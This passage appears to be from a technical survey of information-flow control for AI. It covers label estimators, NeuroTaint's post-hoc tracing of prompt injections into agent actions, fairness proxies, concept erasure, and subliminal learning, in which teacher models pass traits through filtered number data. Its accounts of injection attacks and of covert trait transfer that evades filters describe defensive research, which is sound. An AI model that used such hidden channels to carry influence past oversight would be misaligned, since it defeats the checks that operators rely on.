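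In tests on four models, Sightline missed about 1% of true flows at this setting and removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels. The best competing method for each model removed 22–38%. GIF removed at most 12%, partly because its scores shrink when a model is confident. With a 5% miss rate allowed on Qwen3-8B, all of GIF's misses were among the most confident fifth of outputs, where it missed 27.4% of true flows and Sightline missed 10.1%. The tests measured visible use of an input, which GIF was not designed to measure.

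A simpler method deletes each input in turn and checks how the output changes. When the same content appeared three times in a prompt, deleting one copy changed little, and the method became only slightly better than guessing on some models.

For agents, the researchers used a target of 5%. Sightline halved label creep on AgentDojo but in doing so missed 3.9% of true flows. A policy that used its labels blocked all 34 attack calls. Even if the attacks were independent, this result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

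The guarantee's main weakness is that it assumes new cases resemble the old ones. An attacker may choose text that Sightline misses, and AgentDojo's attacks were not written to evade Sightline. The definition of a true flow is also limited because it relies on a single run, which can't show everything an output depends on. Three language models read each prompt and output and voted on whether the output visibly reflected the input.

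Sightline also doesn't regenerate the output, so if it wrongly drops a secret document's label, the system releases text that the model wrote with that document in its input. After the same mistake, Siddiqui and colleagues' method would generate a new answer without the document. A designer could combine the two by having Sightline choose the documents and the model answer again using only those, but the choice could still leak information.

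### NeuroTaint

An auditor can also look for influence after an agent has finished. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which uses the agent's log of tool calls, reasoning and memory to reconstruct how untrusted text reached a sensitive action. It keeps track of where stored text came from across sessions, so it can connect Thursday's report to a document the agent saved on Monday.

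One method checks whether untrusted text influenced an AI agent's sensitive actions. For each action, it searches the arguments for a unique marker that it attached to the source, then for copied fragments, and then for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action had the source contained nothing relevant. This can reveal that an email caused a transfer even if none of the email's words appear in the transfer.

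The judge's answer is a prediction, since NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent. NeuroTaint also removes only one source at a time. If two emails contain the same instruction and either alone would have been enough, the judge may correctly predict in both cases that the agent would have acted anyway, and NeuroTaint could miss both.

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence a sensitive action. The table gives the share of these 200 cases that NeuroTaint and a detector based on FIDES missed.

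| Evidence of the flow | Scenarios | NeuroTaint missed | FIDES-style detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 0% | 40% |
| Copied fragments | 45 | 0% | 20% |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 12% | 53% |
| Small part of a long document | 15 | 0% | 60% |
| Influence on the decision only | 40 | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| All | 200 | 6.5% | 46% |

In the 200 scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and the FIDES-style detector raised 106.

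The comparison gives little evidence about FIDES as a defence, because the detector looks for a known path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, whereas FIDES labels everything its planner reads and checks each call before it happens. The detector raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it did not recognise their tools. The benchmark's labels also describe what each scenario was designed to do, not what the agent did. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, NeuroTaint's miss rate rose to 45%, partly because the stronger model often refused to take the action.

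### Audits and guarantees

A miss rate of 6.5% can be acceptable in an audit, because an investigator who wants to know which email caused a payment would otherwise have to read the whole log. NeuroTaint's audit takes about a quarter of a second per run and flagged 203 of the 400 scenarios. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed only those, it identified 89.5% of the harmful flows with no false alarms. Estimates can also help developers find labels that block too much. They can add warnings to a system that already enforces the join rule, and a missed warning doesn't make that system less strict.

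Removing a label to let an action proceed is different, because each missed influence can allow a forbidden flow. If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. An attacker who learns from failures could succeed more often.

An operator who needs a guarantee can use secure multi-execution and show the estimates only to someone cleared to read every input. Suppose Alice is allowed to read the fraud memo and wants to send the manager an answer. GIF or Sightline can help her check whether her draft relies on the memo, but sending it is still declassification, and she has to decide whether the draft reveals too much. If the manager's answer must not depend on the memo at all, the model should write it from only the two public profiles, regardless of the estimates for Alice's draft.

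## Influence that arrives through permitted inputs

If the model writes the manager's answer from only the two public office profiles, the answer satisfies noninterference with respect to the fraud memo. But if the Rome profile mentions that the office has just replaced its finance team, the model may well recommend Rome, and the manager may guess what the memo says. The suspected fraud led to both the memo and the new finance team, so the answer can match the memo even though no path inside the system connects them.

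Under noninterference, the output has no functional dependence on the forbidden input, so changing that input alone doesn't change the output. The output may still depend on it statistically. If a permitted input varies with the forbidden one, the output can help someone predict the forbidden input.

### A lending example

A bank's model receives each applicant's postcode but not their group. It approves everyone in postcode 1 and nobody in postcode 2. In group A, 80% of applicants live in postcode 1, compared with 20% in group B.

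Changing an applicant's group while keeping the postcode fixed never changes the decision, so noninterference holds exactly. Yet the bank approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. If the groups are the same size, anyone who guesses that an approved applicant belongs to group A will be right 80% of the time.

Using the postcode differently doesn't help much. If the model approves a share a₁ of applicants in postcode 1 and a₂ in postcode 2, the gap between the groups is

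(0.8a₁ + 0.2a₂) − (0.2a₁ + 0.8a₂) = 0.6(a₁ − a₂).

Under noninterference, the gap closes only if the postcode doesn't affect the decision. The bank could equalise the rates by also approving three quarters of group B's applicants in postcode 2, but then the decision would depend on the group, which noninterference forbids.

In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Teuber and Beckert (2023) prove that noninterference guarantees equal approval rates across groups if group is statistically independent of the other inputs. The postcode violates that premise because it is correlated with group. Conversely, equal rates don't imply noninterference. In one of their examples, a program approves members of group 1 with attribute 1 and members of group 2 with attribute 2. If the two attributes are equally common within each group, the program approves half of each group, but changing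 anyone's group while keeping their attribute would reverse their decision.

One way to handle correlated inputs is to put a causal model in front of the program. In a lending program, for example, the model would calculate an applicant's postcode from their group and other background factors, so changing the group could change the postcode and therefore the decision. Comparing two runs that differ only in the applicant's group then detects the problem, if someone can supply a correct causal model.

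### Proxy use

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, look for stand-ins for a protected attribute among a program's intermediate results. A program has proxy use of the attribute if one of these results is closely associated with it and changing that result can change the output. They measure the association between a result X and an attribute Z by

d(X, Z) = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z),

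where H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both, in bits, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The measure is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the probability that the output changes when X takes the value it has for another randomly chosen person. With groups of equal size, the postcode has an association of 0.16 and an influence of 0.5. Datta and colleagues describe 0.1 on both measures as relatively strong proxy use.

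Statistics about outcomes can miss a proxy. In one example, a retailer sends advertisements for baby products to customers whose purchases suggest pregnancy. To hide this, it also sends the advertisements to other customers, who never look at them. Pregnant customers are then no more likely than others to receive one, but the program still uses purchases as a proxy for pregnancy.

Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on a program's input–output behaviour can meet four reasonable conditions:

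- Using the attribute directly counts as use.
- Replacing the attribute with a perfect predictor of it still counts as use.
- Inputs that have no effect make no difference.
- A program whose inputs are independent of the attribute doesn't use it.

The conditions conflict in a small example. Let z record whether a customer is pregnant, let u be a coin toss, and let y record whether z and u match. A program that outputs whether y and z match uses z directly. Replacing z in that program with "whether y and u match", which always has the same value, gives a new program that outputs the coin toss u whatever y is. Under the second condition the new program uses pregnancy, but under the last two it doesn't. Datta and colleagues therefore define proxy use by the steps written in the program.

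Dropping an input doesn't reliably remove its proxies. In one experiment, a decision tree trained to predict income from census data without marital status used family relationship, which was nearly the same information. When family relationship was also dropped and the tree was retrained, it combined age, sex and capital losses into another proxy. A repair algorithm can replace the part of the model that computes a proxy with a constant, but a person has to decide which proxies are unacceptable. For example, study time predicted students' alcohol use, but it is also a reasonable basis for predicting their grades.

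Their software handles decision trees, linear models and similar programs. It can miss many weak proxies that influence the output only in combination. This is a serious gap for neural networks, which often spread information over many activations.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure edits a network's activations so that they no longer reveal an attribute. The method in *LEACE* (2023) makes the smallest edit that gives every group defined by the attribute the same average activations. *LEACE* proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear predictor, which uses a weighted sum of the activations, from achieving a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

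Other predictors may still succeed. Suppose an activation is 1 for half of group A, −1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone in group B. The activation averages 0 in both groups, so the method changes nothing. But its square is 1 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B, which identifies the group perfectly. The nonlinear functions in a network's later layers can make the same distinction.

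In a test on short biographies, researchers edited the activations of the language model BERT so that linear classifiers could no longer recover gender from them. A predictor's accuracy at identifying people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it correctly identified women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the predictor to the edited activations. One possible reason is that the edit equalises the average activations of women and men overall, but not within individual professions such as nursing.

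*LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says existing nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees. Even successful erasure can remove too much. If the only activation in the bank's model is the postcode, the method in *LEACE* replaces every applicant's postcode with the average, and the model can no longer distinguish any applicants.

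### Subliminal learning

A postcode at least has an obvious connection to where a group lives. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one language model to another through text that seems to have nothing to do with it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number-sequence experiment as follows:

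1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, for example.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers with up to ten more. From 30,000 replies, the researchers discard any that aren't correctly formatted numbers and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those replies without the system prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from a model without the prompt.

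The effect varied widely. When the teacher's prompt expressed a preference for Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

A model with two weights, p and q, shows how a student can acquire a teacher's preference through number scores alone. Both weights start at 0. The model's score for some number is p + q, and its preference for owls is q. Giving the teacher this preference raises its q to 1, so its number score is also 1. A student starts from the same weights and learns only to match that score. With a step size of 0.5, its p and q both rise to 0.5, so it acquires half of the teacher's preference without seeing an owl. In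 a model with different starting weights, the number score might be p − q, and matching a score of 1 would then lower q to −0.5.

The original theorem makes this more general. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ_T. If the student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's output f on any input, its change is approximately

Δ_S = η(∇f · Δ_T)∇f, so Δ_S · Δ_T = η(∇f · Δ_T)² ≥ 0.

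Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This is guaranteed only for one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may not stay aligned if the teacher has moved far from its initial weights.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests longer training on networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. A student network trained only to match a teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise still recognised 55% of real digits. When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing, but this fix requires knowing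 which trait to remove.

### How far a shared starting model matters

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting model, but can happen when they don't. They trained students on number sequences and counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did. The first three rows use versions of Pythia, a small open language model.

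| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the preference transfers because the teacher's prompt shifts its activations mostly in one direction and the student learns a similar shift. When they removed that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Other models represent the same preference differently, which would explain why the numbers affect them less.

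Subliminal learning also depends on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the effect appears only with low-rank adapters of a suitable size. Tang and colleagues have since produced it by updating all of a model's weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller adapters transmitted more when the learning rate was tuned for each adapter size. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained by updating all its weights. With more data, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference.

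A test can easily miss the trait if it omits the system prompt used in training. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model named wolves in 50% of answers with that prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

### Filtering as declassification

Changing the teacher's prompt or training data changes the numbers it writes, which changes the student trained on them. This is functional dependence. Denning's rule would give the numbers the label of everything that shaped the teacher, so a filter that approves them as harmless declassifies them. The filter checks what each reply means, but the student learns from the exact frequencies and order of the numbers.

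By the two-run test, a filter releases nothing about the preference only if accepted replies have the same distribution whether the teacher is neutral or loves owls. Suppose one number makes up 1% of the neutral teacher's output and 1.1% of the owl-loving teacher's. No single reply looks unusual, but 10,000 replies can contain 100,000 numbers. The expected counts are then 1,000 and 1,100, while chance typically moves such a count by only about 32. Tang and colleagues showed that number frequencies can contribute to the transfer. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched the frequencies of its first numbers, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo.

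*A Model for Delimited Information Release* describes laundering attacks, which use a permitted release to reveal more than its designer intended. For example, a program that may publish only an average salary could first overwrite every salary with Alice's, so that the published average is her salary. Subliminal learning needs no attacker, but the rule fails in a similar way, because approved content carries information that no one considered when approving it.

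Better detection can narrow the gap. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a neutral model's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered teachers' prompts from such data, even when students hadn't picked up the trait. Feng and colleagues also studied another version of the experiment, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter removes every answer that seems to hint at its preference. The remaining answers can still influence unrelated models, probably because they contain subtle hints that a more careful reader could find.

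The choice of training data can carry a trait even when the teacher model writes none of the data. In logit-linear selection, the teacher scores pairs of existing answers by how much its prompt increases its preference for one over the other, and training on the highest-scoring pairs can transmit the preference. This is an implicit flow, so a model used as a filter can add its own influence to the data it selects.

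Skills can also pass from a teacher model to a student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then trained students on its answers to general instructions. In the best case, a student counted correctly 59.8% of the time, compared with about 27% for the original model. So if a developer generates harmless training text with a model whose sensitive module is switched on, a model trained on that text might pick up part of what the module learned.

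### A restricted fact in a public document

Suppose the name of the company's takeover target appears both in the merger memo, which only Alice and Bob may read, and in a document that everyone may read. The assistant can get the name from the public document and tell Charlie. Editing only the memo doesn't change the answer he gets, so retrieval still satisfies noninterference.

Whether this is a leak depends on how the name got into the public document. If the company announced the takeover, the name is no longer secret. But if Bob pasted a paragraph from the memo into the style guide, the comparison starts too late, because it holds the style guide fixed after the secret has entered it. A comparison that started before he copied the text would reveal the flow, and Denning's rule would give the pasted paragraph the memo's label.

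The starting point also matters for subliminal learning. If both runs start from the same filtered numbers, changing the teacher can't affect the student, but if they start from the teacher's prompt, it can. In the lending example, no program made the postcode depend on the group, so a tracker had no step at which to attach a label.

### Choosing a remedy

Better labels can fix the problems with Bob's pasted paragraph and with the unlabelled forget documents that gradient masks have to absorb. They also help with text written by a model, which should keep the labels of the model's training data and prompt until someone deliberately releases the text. If a student model trained on such text must not depend on a restricted source, a model that never had access to that source should write the text. Using a student from a different model family only weakens the source's influence.

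The lending example needs a different policy, because the group label was correct and the model satisfied it. The bank has to decide whether it wants equal approval rates, a ban on certain proxies, or only a ban on using the group itself. These goals can conflict, as the approval rates showed. Similarly, when several people's records contain the same secret, differential privacy has to protect them as a group.

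Restricting inputs can't hide a fact that follows from information the task requires. An insurer that prices flood cover by location can't stop its prices from revealing location, or whatever location reveals about a customer's group. If a newspaper has independently reported the takeover, an assistant allowed to read the newspaper can repeat the name without access to the memo. The company can forbid answers about the takeover, but that rule restricts outputs and has to cover true statements from public sources as well as leaks.
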